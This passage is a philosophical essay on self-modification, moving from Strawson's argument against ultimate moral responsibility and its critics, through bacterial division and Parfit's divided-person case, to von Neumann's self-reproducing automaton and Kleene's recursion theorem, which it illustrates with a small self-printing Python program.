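If she then works to change herself to fit the conclusion, as Gertler's Diane did by meditating, she is doing what Callard calls self-cultivation. Callard agrees that people do this all the time. A man who resolves to give up smoking has good reason to obey his resolution later, because he made it when he was thinking clearly and the craving will cloud his judgment. But someone who doesn't yet appreciate music knows less about its value than the person she hopes to become, so her present judgment has no such advantage over her later judgment.

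One of Callard's examples of self-cultivation, which she takes from the philosopher Jean Hampton, is an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown since he was a teenager. His parents discouraged him, so he went to MIT and then to Wall Street, but he eventually quit his job and went to clown school. He needed courage, but he had very little to learn about what he wanted.

Joseph Raz makes the bolder claim that people create new reasons for themselves when they take on goals and commitments, much as a father who promises his son fireworks acquires a duty to provide them. Callard replies that the father made the promise either for a reason he already had or for no reason, so the dilemma applies here too.

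### The later self as a standard

Philosophers often compare a person who changes to Otto Neurath's boat, which its crew has to rebuild at sea. Nobody can step outside her own character to work on it, just as the sailors cannot put their boat in dry dock. Callard points out that people can still do more than patch themselves up. To think otherwise is to confuse Neurath's boat with the ship of Theseus, which is supposed to stay the same while its planks are replaced. The only rule for Neurath's boat is that the people on board do the work. They could turn a rowing boat into a warship, or even an aeroplane, without touching land.

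Callard calls this kind of change aspiration. The woman who wants to love music has glimpsed something in it that she can't yet fully appreciate. She takes a class and tries to please her teacher. She arranges to meet a friend at the symphony so that she can't slip off to a film, and she pinches herself to stay awake. She does these things because she is trying to become someone who loves music and wouldn't need to do them, and she regards herself as an imperfect version of that person.

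Callard's solution is that the later self sets the standard for the earlier one. Strawson's dilemma requires that the old and new selves be connected, and that the new self have some value that doesn't depend on the old self's values. These requirements conflict only if the old values have to justify the new ones. If the connection is instead that the woman's present efforts make sense in light of what she will later appreciate, her new value can still be independent of her old ones.

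Callard's account does not require the future to cause the past, though it may sound that way, because she separates what causes an action from what makes it a good one. The woman goes to the concert because of the glimpse she has already had. Her later appreciation is only the standard for judging whether she is going about it in the right way.

The separation works, but it makes the later self less important than Callard suggests. If the woman died after a year of concerts, still pinching herself, the person she was trying to become would never exist, yet her efforts would have been just as sensible. She was guided by an idea of someone who loves music, and it was a good guide because music is worth loving.

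Callard considers the proposal that the value of music guides the aspirant, and replies that pinching oneself counts as a response to music only because it is a step toward listening properly. That is true, but a step can be toward a goal that nobody ever reaches. Her next chapter, *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, gives the value itself an even larger role. She holds that nobody can aspire to be a gangster, because there is no value in it to learn. A gangster might look back on his apprenticeship with satisfaction, so a later self's approval is not enough to make a change count as aspiration.

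Callard has a good answer to her own dilemma, but it is much less clear that she answers Strawson. Two women might have the same glimpse at the same concert, and only one of them go back. If she goes back because she is more curious or more patient, Strawson will ask whether she chose to be that way. Callard has shown how someone can acquire a value that her old values didn't imply, but Strawson never denied that this was possible. In the later chapter she does argue that people are responsible for their good values to the extent that they aspired to them. A defender of Strawson can accept that the music lover deserves credit in this sense and still deny that she is responsible for being the sort of person who would aspire.

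### Self-forming actions and luck

Robert Kane tries to stop the regress with a special kind of choice. He is a libertarian about free will, meaning he thinks that people have free will and that this requires determinism to be false. According to Kane, people sometimes face a hard choice between what they ought to do and what they want, and their characters incline them both ways. How much effort they make, and whether it succeeds, is partly undetermined. Kane came to call these choices self-forming actions because people make themselves who they are through them. People can also be responsible for later choices that follow easily from their characters, because these earlier struggles formed those characters.

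At a party, for example, a woman who has resolved to have only one drink might struggle over whether to have another. If she refuses, refusing will be a little easier next time. Years later she may refuse without any struggle and still deserve credit for it.

Strawson asks how an undetermined outcome helps to make an agent responsible. If her effort happened to succeed and improved her character, he asks, "why am I not merely lucky?" He adds that if responsibility depends on determinism being false, nobody can know whether anyone is responsible, because nobody can show that it is false.

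Philosophical Disquisitions' *Present Luck and Little Agents* (2011) spells out the worry about luck. Suppose Joe makes an undetermined choice to do A. Then in another possible world with exactly the same past and laws, he doesn't do A. Joe's thoughts, desires and character are part of that past, so they are the same in both worlds. Nothing about Joe therefore accounts for the difference, and which world is actual seems to be a matter of luck.

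Kane has replied that a person in this position is trying to do both things, so whether the woman at the party refuses the drink or takes it, she succeeds in something she was trying to do. The success is still her own even if chance affected whether the attempt succeeded. Similarly, a man who deliberately breaks a glass table by bringing his arm down on it in a rage can't excuse himself by saying that the glass might have held.

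This is a good reason to think that the woman acted on purpose, whichever choice she made. It doesn't explain why she refused when she might just as well have given in. People who find luck troubling usually want that explained, since her later character depends on which she did.

Strawson takes Kane to accept step 2, that people must be responsible for their characters to be responsible for their actions. In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Hartman doubts that Kane does, because Kane denies that responsibility for a free action must always come from responsibility for an earlier one. On this reading, the woman's first struggle doesn't require any earlier action for which she was responsible, so the regress stops there.

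Other libertarians instead give the agent an additional causal role. Timothy O'Connor holds that agents themselves cause their choices, and that this can't be reduced to their thoughts and desires causing them. Strawson considers a similar picture, in which a self separate from the person's character takes the person's inclinations into account and then decides. He replies that this self, which did not make itself, would also decide as it does either because of what it is like or by chance.

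### Young agents

Alfred Mele, who is undecided between libertarianism and its rivals, has suggested that libertarians should accept luck and look at how responsibility begins. According to the summary of his 2006 book *Free Will and Luck* in Philosophical Disquisitions, a small child makes trivial decisions, has little control over her impulses, and barely understands the consequences of her actions. Mele thinks that because so little is at stake, she can be slightly responsible for such a decision even though its outcome was partly luck.

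These early decisions change the odds of later ones. A girl who happens to leave her brother's biscuit alone and sees how pleased he is becomes a little more likely to leave the next one. As she grows up, her conduct depends more on what she has made of herself and less on luck, so she becomes more responsible for it.

David Blumenfeld objects that the features Mele lists, such as poor impulse control and ignorance of the consequences, usually excuse people, so they can hardly make a child responsible for a lucky decision. If luck would leave an adult with no responsibility at all in the same situation, it is hard to see how a child could have some. Blumenfeld also points out that children sometimes make undetermined choices that lack these features, and that Mele doesn't explain what to think about those choices.

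The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks luck removes responsibility completely, but Hartman doesn't think this. His account of how responsibility begins is similar to Mele's. Hartman argues that once a child can recognise reasons and act on them, she is slightly responsible for what she does, even though she didn't choose to have these abilities. As she acts, she becomes more responsible for her character, which makes her more responsible for what she does next. Strawson thinks responsibility can only pass from one choice to another, but Hartman thinks it can also arise from abilities for which nobody is responsible.

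Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, asks whether someone could be responsible for the first thing she ever did. He imagines Athena, who comes into existence by magic with a full set of beliefs, desires and values, and who can get rid of any value she doesn't want. Mele doesn't claim that such a being is possible, but if she is, he thinks she could be responsible for her first action without having made herself who she is.

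The past can still matter in another way. In a second case, a woman has worked hard to become exceptionally kind. One night, without her consent, someone replaces her values with those of a ruthless killer, and she acts on them the next morning. Most people will feel some pull toward thinking that she isn't responsible. Mele explains this by saying that a responsible person must not have a past of that sort. This condition is much weaker than requiring people to have created their own characters, and both ordinary people and Athena can meet it.

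Strawson would presumably find Athena no more responsible than anyone else, since she owes the values she starts with to whatever magic produced her. The power to shed values doesn't change this, because she would need some value to choose which ones to shed.

### The first mammal

Daniel Dennett uses an argument about mammals, which he takes from the philosopher David Sanford, to suggest that Kane doesn't need a special kind of choice to stop the regress:

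1. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother.
2. If there have been any mammals, there have been only finitely many.
3. But if there has been even one mammal, then by step 1 it had a mammal for a mother, who also had one, and so on, so there have been infinitely many.

Therefore there have never been any mammals.

Mammals obviously exist, so the first step must be false. Yet no biologist could point to an animal that was clearly a mammal and whose mother clearly wasn't. The ancestors of mammals changed a little in each generation until, after many millions of years, their descendants were plainly mammals. *Evolution Beyond Determinism* (Brincker, 2015) quotes a passage from *Freedom Evolves* in which Dennett advises people to "quell our desire to draw lines".

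The step about mothers corresponds, in Strawson's argument, to the claim that every responsible choice comes from a character for which the person is already responsible. That claim too leads to an impossible infinite series and might be false, even if nobody could identify the first responsible choice in anyone's life. A woman of forty can be responsible for refusing a drink, even though she was responsible for nothing at age two and didn't become responsible on any particular birthday.

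Gradualism shows that failing to find a first responsible choice doesn't prove that there are no responsible choices. Strawson needs his second step to hold without exception, even for people who are only slightly responsible.

A defender of Strawson can reply that the argument about mammals must contain a mistake because everyone already knows that mammals exist. But whether anyone is ultimately responsible is the very question in dispute, so the argument against it can't be dismissed by assuming that its conclusion is absurd.

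The second reply is stronger. Biologists can describe the features that the ancestors of mammals gradually acquired, such as fur and the ability to produce milk, and an animal can have some of these without the rest. A growing child also gradually acquires self-control, foresight and a grasp of other people's feelings. But each of these comes from her genes, her upbringing, chance or her own earlier efforts, and those efforts came from the same sources. If a three-year-old has no ultimate responsibility, it is hard to see how adding more self-control could produce any. Gradualism explains how children become responsible in the sense that depends on such abilities. Strawson can accept this, because his argument is about ultimate responsibility.

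### Whether anyone needs ultimate responsibility

The argument now depends on step 2, and on whether it describes a kind of responsibility that people believe in. Compatibilists, who think that responsibility is compatible with determinism, reject the step. In their view, a person is responsible for what she does as long as nothing like a threat, a compulsion or a hypnotic command made her do it. Strawson says many of them cheerfully admit that this falls short of true responsibility, because they think nobody could have that. He replies that true responsibility is what most people care about. Jean-Paul Sartre and Immanuel Kant both held that people must be responsible for their own characters. Strawson also reports that only two of his students rejected his argument in fifteen years.

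Students who have just heard the argument from Strawson are not the best evidence of what people ordinarily think. Hartman argues that ordinary intuitions conflict. He describes two people who pass a beggar. Either would have helped if he had been well brought up, but only one of them was, and only he stops. Most people would praise him more than the other, though neither chose his upbringing. If they are right, step 2 is false. But many people also feel that nobody should get credit for what was outside his control, which supports step 2. Strawson therefore has to explain why only the second intuition is correct.

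Hartman also suggests why step 2 is tempting. Susan Wolf describes JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, who grows up at his father's side and learns to have people tortured on a whim. It seems doubtful that JoJo is fully responsible, because his upbringing damaged his ability to see what is wrong with torture. People may generalise from cases like his and conclude that any upbringing one didn't choose makes one less responsible. But a good upbringing gives people the ability that JoJo lacks.

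Ultimate responsibility may not even be worth having. Klemick, in *Two Sorts of Self-Creation*, imagines a self that has to choose all its values without relying on any it already has. Such a self would have no basis for preferring kindness to cruelty, so it could choose well only by luck. Klemick thinks people have a more modest control over what they care about. As far as he can tell, his actions helped shape each of his own deepest concerns. His choices depended on earlier concerns, which themselves depended on earlier choices.

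Strawson can accept nearly all of this. He thinks true responsibility is impossible, so it doesn't trouble him that nobody can describe having it or benefiting from it. He needs only the claim that people believe in it. In an interview, *The Buck Stops -- Where?*, he says that true responsibility can be proved impossible with complete certainty, but that he can't really accept this himself. If he still finds the belief hard to give up after decades of arguing against it, other people probably hold it too.

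For many purposes, the belief makes no difference. Friends can admire the woman who got over her craving, and she can be glad that she did it herself. A court can fine a drunk driver to discourage others. But someone who thinks the driver should suffer because he deserves it, even if no good comes of it, relies on the kind of responsibility that Strawson attacks.

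## Organisms that divide

When a bacterium divides, the new cells may grow, swim or resist poisons differently from the old one, and the difference comes from the old cell's own activity. If this is self-modification, a system can modify itself without deliberating or deserving credit or blame for what it becomes. But a cell that has split in two may no longer exist, so it isn't obvious that the dispositions it changed were its own.

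### What each daughter inherits

*Escherichia coli* is a rod-shaped bacterium that reproduces by binary fission. The cell grows longer, copies its DNA, builds a wall across its middle and separates into two cells. Each daughter gets a copy of the DNA and about half of everything else. Each also has one newly built end, or pole, and one that came from the mother. Since the mother's two poles were of different ages, one daughter inherits an older pole than its sister.

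Many biologists thought that bacteria that divide symmetrically didn't age, because neither daughter looked like a parent. In *Aging and Death in an Organism That Reproduces by Morphologically Symmetric Division*, Stewart, Madden and colleagues (2005) tested this idea by filming 94 colonies for up to nine generations and using software to track 35,049 cells and the ages of their poles. In 7,953 pairs of sisters, the cell with the older pole grew 2.2% more slowly on average. The gap widened when a cell inherited the old pole several times in a row, while cells that repeatedly inherited the newer pole grew faster for about three divisions. Sixteen cells stopped growing, and they had inherited the old pole more often than chance would predict.

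Old-pole cells lost about 1% of their initial growth rate per division, which would stop growth after about 100 divisions. Nobody had watched a cell for that long. A later experiment followed old-pole cells for 200 generations and found no decline after the tenth. Other critics suspected that the fluorescent proteins and strong light in the early experiments had caused the ageing. To test this, Łapińska, Glover and colleagues (2019), in *Bacterial ageing in the absence of external stressors*, filmed unmodified cells under weak light for up to 24 generations. Old-pole cells still took longer to divide than their sisters, and the slowing levelled off. The sample was only ten pairs of cells in each of two runs, but the result fits both earlier experiments.

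The cause of ageing is less certain. *Protein aggregation drives cell aging in a size-specific manner in Escherichia coli* (2025) attributes it to clumps of damaged protein, but Łapińska and colleagues saw no such clumps in their ageing cells. *Spatial and temporal distribution of ribosomes in single cells reveals aging differences* (2024) mentions two other studies that reached different conclusions about how closely damaged protein is associated with slow growth, though those studies stressed the cells in different ways.

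Old-pole cells also have an advantage. *Microfluidics for long-term single-cell time-lapse microscopy* reports that they get more than their share of the cell's main efflux pump, which expels harmful substances, and pump more actively as a result. The same daughter cell can therefore inherit both a disposition to grow slowly and a disposition to expel poisons.

Another bacterium, *Caulobacter crescentus*, produces two daughters that look clearly different under a microscope. *Periplasmic Acid Stress Increases Cell Division Asymmetry (Polar Aging) of Escherichia coli* describes one as having a stalk and the other a flagellum, the whip-like tail that bacteria swim with. The stalked cell stays in place and keeps producing swimmers, but *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of ROS* reports that the time it needs to make a new one rises from 2.6 hours to 5.

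### A pattern inherited without genes

*Paramecium* is a much larger single-celled organism. It swims by beating thousands of tiny hairs, called cilia, which cover its surface in about 70 lengthwise rows. In *Cytoplasmic Inheritance of the Organization of the Cell Cortex in Paramecium Aurelia*, Beisson and Sonneborn (1965) studied cells in which some of these rows ran backwards, which they could produce by grafting a small patch of surface the wrong way round.

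At first the graft left only a few short stretches of reversed cilia, which grew into complete rows over the next two or three divisions. The cells swam with a twist that increased with the number of reversed rows. Their descendants kept the reversed rows for hundreds of divisions. Crosses with normal cells ruled out a genetic explanation, because mating *Paramecium* exchange nuclei but each keeps its own surface.

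*Origins of cellular geometry* explains how the pattern copies itself. Each cilium grows from a structure called a basal body, and a new basal body always forms at a fixed position relative to an existing one. In a reversed row, the existing basal bodies face backwards, so the new ones do too.

On David Lewis's account, a thing's dispositions depend on its intrinsic properties. Here the relevant property is the reversed rows that the daughter inherits, which make it twist when it swims. In *Agency in the Evolutionary Transition to Multicellularity*, Newman, Benítez and colleagues make a similar claim about cells in general, that offspring inherit the capacity to show a disposition rather than the disposition itself.

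The graft was not self-modification, because the experimenters made the change, much as an illness might make a drinker stop drinking. But they reversed only a few short stretches, and the cell's own growth extended these into whole rows, which made its descendants swim less straight than it had.

### The argument from division

These cases suggest an argument about what self-modification requires:

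1. A dividing cell changes the dispositions of later cells by its own activity.
2. Changing later dispositions by one's own activity is self-modification.
3. A cell doesn't weigh reasons, so it has no deliberative agency.

Therefore self-modification does not require deliberative agency.

One genuine example is enough to establish this conclusion. However, the cells give little support to the further claim, by analogy, that people also change themselves without deliberation. The drinker who practises refusing whisky has a reason for doing it and knows what she hopes to become. Even the woman who falls into a nightly habit pours each glass on purpose. The argument also does not apply to self-directed action, which is intentional by definition.

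A critic could still reject the first step by denying that division is something the cell does. They could also attack the second step, because it leaves unclear whose dispositions have to change.

### Whether the cell does anything

Division could be something an organism does or something that only happens in it. If a woman digests her breakfast while walking to work, the walking is something she does, but the digestion seems only to happen in her, although her body carries out both.

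Moss (2024), in *Concepts of Agency*, describes two extremes that the philosopher Samir Okasha uses to compare ideas of agency. At the undemanding extreme, anything caused by an internal force counts as an action. At the other, an action must express a prior mental intention. Cell division meets the first standard, since no outside force pulls the cell apart, but fails the second.

Barandiaran and colleagues' account of minimal agency lies between the two. Its three conditions concern a system's boundary, the source of its activity and its norm. *E. coli* builds its own boundary and makes the wall that divides it. Its division also has a norm, because it can go wrong, for instance by leaving one daughter without DNA. A virus meets the source condition less fully. In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) argue that viruses are not agents, because they cannot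 replicate without a host cell.

But Soto and Sonnenschein also require an agent to act on its environment, as an animal does when it eats another. Barandiaran and colleagues similarly require an agent to control how it interacts with its surroundings. Division mostly rearranges the cell itself. So a bacterium can be a minimal agent because of how it swims toward food, but its division, like digestion, is not an exercise of agency.

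Newman and colleagues think a slime mould acts as an agent when it finds its way through a maze, but an amoeba that divides on reaching a certain mass does not. Division is useful to the amoeba, but it is automatic, and they reserve agency for systems that can respond to the same situation in more than one way. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé hold that there is no life without agency, and they count an organism's basic life processes as agency, as well as its behaviour. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "agency", since both groups could accept the same description of the amoeba.

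In *Investigations* (2000), Stuart Kauffman defines an autonomous agent as a system that can reproduce itself and carry out at least one thermodynamic work cycle. A work cycle uses energy to do something and then returns the machinery to its starting state, as an engine does with each turn. A bacterium meets this definition, but John von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton does not, because it is a purely mathematical design and does no physical work.

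If Kauffman is right, being able to reproduce is part of what makes a cell an agent, so a cell doesn't have to be an agent already in order to divide. But a mule can't reproduce, and it is hard to believe that a mule refusing to cross a bridge is less of an agent than a bacterium. Kauffman could point out that the mule's cells reproduce, but the mule, not its cells, refuses to cross. Reproducing is also different from modifying, since a cell that made perfect copies of itself would satisfy Kauffman's definition without changing any dispositions.

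Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, ask what it would take for a whole organism to cause something. If a handful of proteins bring about cell division, for example, it may seem wrong to say that the cell does. The standard theory of action faces a similar worry, which philosophers call the problem of the disappearing agent. If causes inside the agent fully produce an action, the agent itself seems to play no part in causing it.

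They propose eight criteria for agency, which organisms can meet to different degrees. An agent must be physically separate from its surroundings, persist through time and generate activity from within. Its parts must work as an integrated whole. Its lowest-level physical details must not fully determine what it does, and different arrangements of those details must be able to produce the same behaviour. Its history must affect what it does, and things must be able to go well or badly for the agent itself.

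*E. coli* meets the criteria about separation and internal activity quite well. Food affects how soon the cell divides, but the cell itself carries out the division. Each part of the cell depends on others to keep going, so it would be misleading to credit division to a few proteins alone. Even so, meeting the criteria doesn't make division an action. The criteria describe systems that can be causes of what they do, and the woman who digests her breakfast also meets them, although digestion isn't an action.

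Potter and Mitchell add that free will involves not only being such a cause but also being able to "want what you want". Frankfurt's unwilling addict doesn't have the will he wants, but a bacterium can't even want a different will.

The argument from division can hold even if division is no more an action than digestion is. Self-modification requires activity by the system, but that activity need not be an action. When someone's digestion adapts to a new diet, for example, her body's own processes have changed her, whether or not she did anything.

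### Whether the change is directed

A change can have a function if natural selection has favoured it, even though neither bacterium has the change in mind as a goal. In *Caulobacter*, a swimming daughter can reach new places while the stalked cell stays put, so the difference between them has an obvious use.

The ageing of *E. coli* is harder to interpret. Stewart and colleagues suggest that repairing all damage may be less efficient than leaving it in one daughter. If so, the unequal division might have evolved because it keeps the other daughter healthy. They also allow that the inequality might have come first and made ageing possible. Slower growth in the old-pole cell would then be a side effect.

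The reversed rows of *Paramecium* are a clearer example. Placing each new basal body next to an old one normally preserves a working body plan, but after the graft it preserves a mistake. People's habits can be similar. The ability to form habits is useful because it saves attention, but it also turns a nightly drink into something a person does without thinking.

The definition of self-modification doesn't require the change to be directed, and these cases suggest that it shouldn't. If it did, whether *E. coli* modifies itself would depend on events in its distant ancestry, even though the cells would be doing the same thing now either way.

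### Does biological agency explain anything?

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) argue in *Biological agency* that biologists should stop calling organisms like bacteria agents. They reject the idea that every organism has a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. In their view, activity that seems goal-directed either involves representing goals, as humans and perhaps some other animals with complex nervous systems do, or is an adaptation, which natural selection explains.

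They deny that a goal can simply be a state that a system reliably reaches, because animals reliably reach death, and nobody thinks death is their goal. The old-pole cells reliably slow down, which raises the same difficulty. No one can tell by watching them whether slowing down is a goal, a side effect of pursuing some other goal, or an accident.

DiFrisco and Gawne also doubt that whole organisms cause their own internal processes. Their example is cell division in yeast, where a subset of genes and proteins controls progress from one stage to the next. To test whether the whole cell is in control, an experimenter would have to alter the whole without altering any part, which is impossible. It also doesn't help to say that a wound heals because the organism has the goal of healing, since that doesn't predict when healing will fail. Research on the signals between cells might predict this.

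In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Philip Ball argues that "Biological agency" makes a category error by treating agency as a competitor to mechanisms. He sees agency as something for biologists to explain, like photosynthesis. Nobody thinks photosynthesis is unreal because it consists of light absorption and chemical reactions. Natural selection also leaves much unexplained. It explains why foxes chase hares, but not how a particular hare decides when to turn. Vision evolved too, and scientists still need optics and neuroscience to understand it.

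This is a good defence of the word "agency" but a weaker defence of agency as a theory. Ball concedes that some supporters of agency have claimed too much. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda proposes that an acceptable account should fit agency among natural causes and show that explanations need it. Ball meets the first requirement by allowing that mechanisms produce agency. For the second, he mainly offers the hope that a general theory will one day describe how organisms set goals and resolve conflicts between them.

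The critics also reject the idea that bacteria have a small degree of the agency that people have. Gradual change may explain why nobody can identify the first mammal, but it doesn't follow that every ancestor of an organism with a complex trait had that trait to a lesser degree. Birds, for example, had wingless ancestors that could not fly at all. DiFrisco was still arguing against the idea in Quanta Magazine (2026), saying that agency is a psychological concept and that extending it to all life risks implying a hidden self-awareness.

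If the critics are right that bacteria are not agents, the argument from division might prove more than intended, because cells would change later dispositions without having even minimal agency. But DiFrisco and Gawne note that internal causes are not special, since the composition of a moon's interior affects how much the tides heat it. Uranium changes how it will behave by decaying, which is an internal process. If every internal process counts as activity, uranium modifies itself, and it is no surprise that self-modification doesn't require deliberation.

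To exclude uranium, the definition needs a stricter idea of activity. The obvious candidate is activity that a system regulates to maintain itself, which is most of what Barandiaran and colleagues mean by minimal agency. So self-modification doesn't require deliberative agency, but it does require minimal agency unless "activity" covers almost anything that happens inside a thing.

### Which cell was the mother?

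Stewart and colleagues suggest viewing the old-pole cell as an ageing parent that repeatedly produces rejuvenated offspring. On this reading, the parent survives each division, and its own later dispositions change because it grows more slowly. It gives faster growth to its offspring, which is a different cell.

Treating one daughter cell as the mother is natural for *Caulobacter*, where one cell keeps the stalk. It is less convincing for *E. coli*, because each daughter keeps one of the mother's ends and about half of its contents, and a slight difference in growth rate is a weak reason to call one of them the mother. If neither daughter is the mother, the mother has no later dispositions to change. It has produced two successors, which are later systems that an agent builds or becomes. For *E. coli*, it is hard to say whether the mother built its successors or became them.

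Potter and Mitchell hold that an organism persists as a pattern of activity, not as a particular collection of atoms. This explains how a cell can survive the replacement of its material. But after a cell divides, the pattern continues in two places, and they don't say which is the original cell.

A different example can avoid this problem for the argument from division. When *E. coli* runs short of glucose and lactose is available, it switches on a group of genes that let it digest lactose. The same cell exists before and after the switch, but it now responds differently to the sugar around it. DiFrisco and Gawne, who discuss this case, say that nothing is gained by calling the switch a choice. The argument requires only that the cell's own machinery changed how the cell would respond.

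Nothing much depends on which bacterium is the mother. People, however, usually care a great deal about whether some future person will be them.

### Parfit's divided man

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a man who is one of identical triplets. An accident fatally injures his body and destroys the brains of his two brothers. Surgeons divide his brain and put one half into each brother's body. Parfit assumes that either half could support the man's whole mental life. Both people wake up believing that they are the original man. They seem to remember his childhood, have his character, and intend to finish what he started.

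What has happened to the man? There seem to be four possible answers:

- He is the person with the left half of his brain.
- He is the person with the right half.
- He is both of them.
- He is neither, and has ceased to exist.

Nothing favours the left half over the right, so identifying him with only one of the two people would be arbitrary. He also can't be both, at least if they are two different people, because if he were both Lefty and Righty, then Lefty and Righty would be the same person. But Lefty may live to ninety while Righty dies within a year.

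The remaining answer is that he is neither. Parfit thinks it would be a mistake to dread this outcome like death, even though it sounds like one. If the surgeons had lost the right half, the man would have survived as Lefty, just as people survive strokes that destroy much of the brain. His relation to Lefty is the same when both operations succeed, so Parfit asks how a double success could be a failure.

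He concludes that Relation R, rather than identity, is what matters in survival. Relation R is psychological connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause. Two people at different times are connected if, for example, the later one remembers what the earlier one did, carries out her intentions or still has her beliefs and desires. Connectedness is strong when there are at least half as many of these direct links as hold from one day to the next in nearly every actual person's life. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of eighty may remember nothing of being six and still be continuous with the girl she was, because these chains run through the days between.

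Relation R can hold between one person and two later people, and connectedness comes in degrees, whereas identity is one-to-one and all-or-nothing. On Parfit's view, a later person is the same person as an earlier one only if relation R holds between them and hasn't branched.

David Lewis wanted to preserve the link between identity and survival. He proposed that there were two people all along, who shared a body and a mind until the operation, much as two roads can share a stretch before they separate. Each person survives the operation without becoming two people. The drawback is that the patient was already two people before the operation, though nobody could have known this without knowing what the surgeons would do.

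Moore and Gottlieb, in *Never forget where you came from*, suggest that personal identity could be a biological fact that holds throughout real lives, even though it may not hold in every imaginable case. They ask why a theory that works for real lives isn't good enough, especially if the imaginary cases are impossible. Some real organisms, such as bacteria, do divide, but they don't help with Parfit's case because a bacterium has no memories or intentions to pass on.

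The doubt is some reason not to draw practical advice from an operation nobody can perform, but it is a weaker objection to Parfit's diagnosis. The case separates two things that always go together in ordinary life, so people can ask which of them they cared about. An impossible case can do that, provided their judgment about it doesn't depend on the details that make it impossible.

### One's own future dispositions

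Suppose the woman who practised refusing whisky for three months then divides, as Parfit's man did. A week later, one of the two resulting women is in a hotel bar and does not want to drink. Did the original woman change her own future dispositions?

If "her own" means the dispositions of someone identical to her, she didn't modify her own future dispositions, because nobody in the bar is her. She would have if the other half of her brain had been lost, even though the three months of practice and their effect on the woman in the bar would have been the same. It would be strange if an accident in another operating theatre determined whether the practice was self-modification. It makes more sense to say that her own future dispositions are those of anyone related to her by Relation R.

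Division might also be unequal, as it is in *E. coli*. Suppose the surgeons could remove the craving from only one half of her brain. Both women would remember the practice, but only one would have stopped wanting to drink. The question "Will I still crave whisky?" would then have no single answer, even if she knew everything each of them would want. A line of bacteria may do well by leaving its damage in one daughter cell, but the woman would have reason to care about both successors as she now cares about herself, so the sobriety of one wouldn't make up for the misery of the other.

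Relation R also matters where nobody divides. Lasting desires and character traits are among the connections between a person and her later self, so every disposition she gets rid of weakens the relation. Losing a taste for whisky would barely affect it, but replacing most of her values in one night would weaken it far more. Parfit's view implies that she would then have less reason to regard the result as her own future. Making the same changes over thirty years could leave as few direct links between the first day and the last, but each day would still be strongly linked to the next.

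Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates. He has socialist ideals and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He asks her to promise never to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. He regards his ideals as essential to him, and he tells her that if he loses them, she should think that he no longer exists.

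In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. She may feel that she can't, because the man she made the promise to is gone and only he could release her. If she takes that literally, the document protected the young man's plans from someone else who inherited his name and land, rather than binding his own future self.

A literal reading goes too far, since the older man presumably remembers signing the document and may have loved the same woman throughout. Parfit's own view allows the more moderate description that the older man is the same person as the younger one but only weakly connected to him. On that description, there is no sharp answer to whether the young man was binding himself or another person.

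## Self-description and what a self-modifying system must leave fixed

A bacterium can divide without knowing anything about itself, but an engineer who wants to improve a machine usually works from a plan of it. A machine that improved itself in the same way would have to contain its own plan. A complete plan shows everything in the machine, including the plan itself, so it seems to require an endless series of smaller plans, each inside the last. The mathematician John von Neumann found a way to avoid this regress in the 1940s, while working on machines that reproduce.

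### One description, used twice

Von Neumann wanted to know whether a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. His design, which Arthur Burks completed and published in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, has a tape and three working parts:

- The constructor reads a tape that describes a machine, and builds that machine.
- The copier duplicates any tape, whatever it describes.
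- The controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and then puts the duplicate tape into the new machine.

The tape describes the constructor, the copier and the controller, but it doesn't describe itself. When the controller starts, the constructor builds a second set of working parts, which has no tape yet. The copier then duplicates the tape without following its instructions. Once the controller inserts the duplicate, the new machine is exactly like the old one. The machine avoids an infinite regress of descriptions within descriptions because it uses the same description both as instructions and as text to copy.

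Cells treat DNA in much the same way, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide. But a cell also passes on about half of its contents directly, which is how *Paramecium* could inherit reversed rows of cilia that were not encoded in any gene. By contrast, if someone bent one of the automaton's arms, its offspring would still have straight arms, because the constructor works only from the tape.

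The design also allows for inherited change. Suppose the tape describes an extra part that plays no role in reproduction, such as a thermostat set to 20 degrees. If something alters that entry to 18, the offspring will have a thermostat set to 18 and a copy of the altered tape, so its own offspring will have the same setting. Von Neumann was thinking of random alterations, like mutations. But a designer could make the controller alter the entry before construction starts, and the machine would then change its successors' dispositions by its own activity.

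### A program that changes its own text

The corresponding result about computer programs is the recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes it as a standard tool for building programs whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions. Let f be any computable function of two inputs, a program's text and some data. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program e that outputs f(e, y) for any data y. In other words, for any computation that takes a program's text as input, some program performs that computation on its own text.

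The proof takes four steps:

1. For any program text x, let s(x) be the text of a program that receives y and runs x on the pair (x, y). A computer can easily write s(x) when given x.
2. Let d be a program that receives (x, y) and outputs f(s(x), y).
3. Let e be s(d). When e receives y, it runs d on (d, y), and the output is f(s(d), y).
4. Since s(d) is e, the output is f(e, y).

So e doesn't have to contain its own text. It contains the text of d and works out its own text from that.

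Here is a short program, in the language Python, that reconstructs its own text and prints a version with one value changed:

```
limit = 3
t = 'limit = {}\nt = {!r}\nprint(t.format(limit - 1, t))'
print(t.format(limit - 1, t))
```

The second line stores a template of the whole program, in which curly brackets mark two gaps. (The characters \n start a new line, and !r puts quotation marks around whatever fills the gap.) The third line fills the first gap with the current limit minus one, and the second gap with the template itself. The output is the same three lines, except that the first is now "limit = 2". Running the output produces a program with a limit of 1. Like the text on von Neumann's tape, the template is used in two ways, as the pattern for the output and as part of what goes into it.

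If the limit controlled another behavior, such as how many messages the program sent before stopping, each version would send fewer than the one before. A program can therefore use a full description of itself to change what later versions will do. This is self-modification, at least if the later versions count as later stages of the same system.

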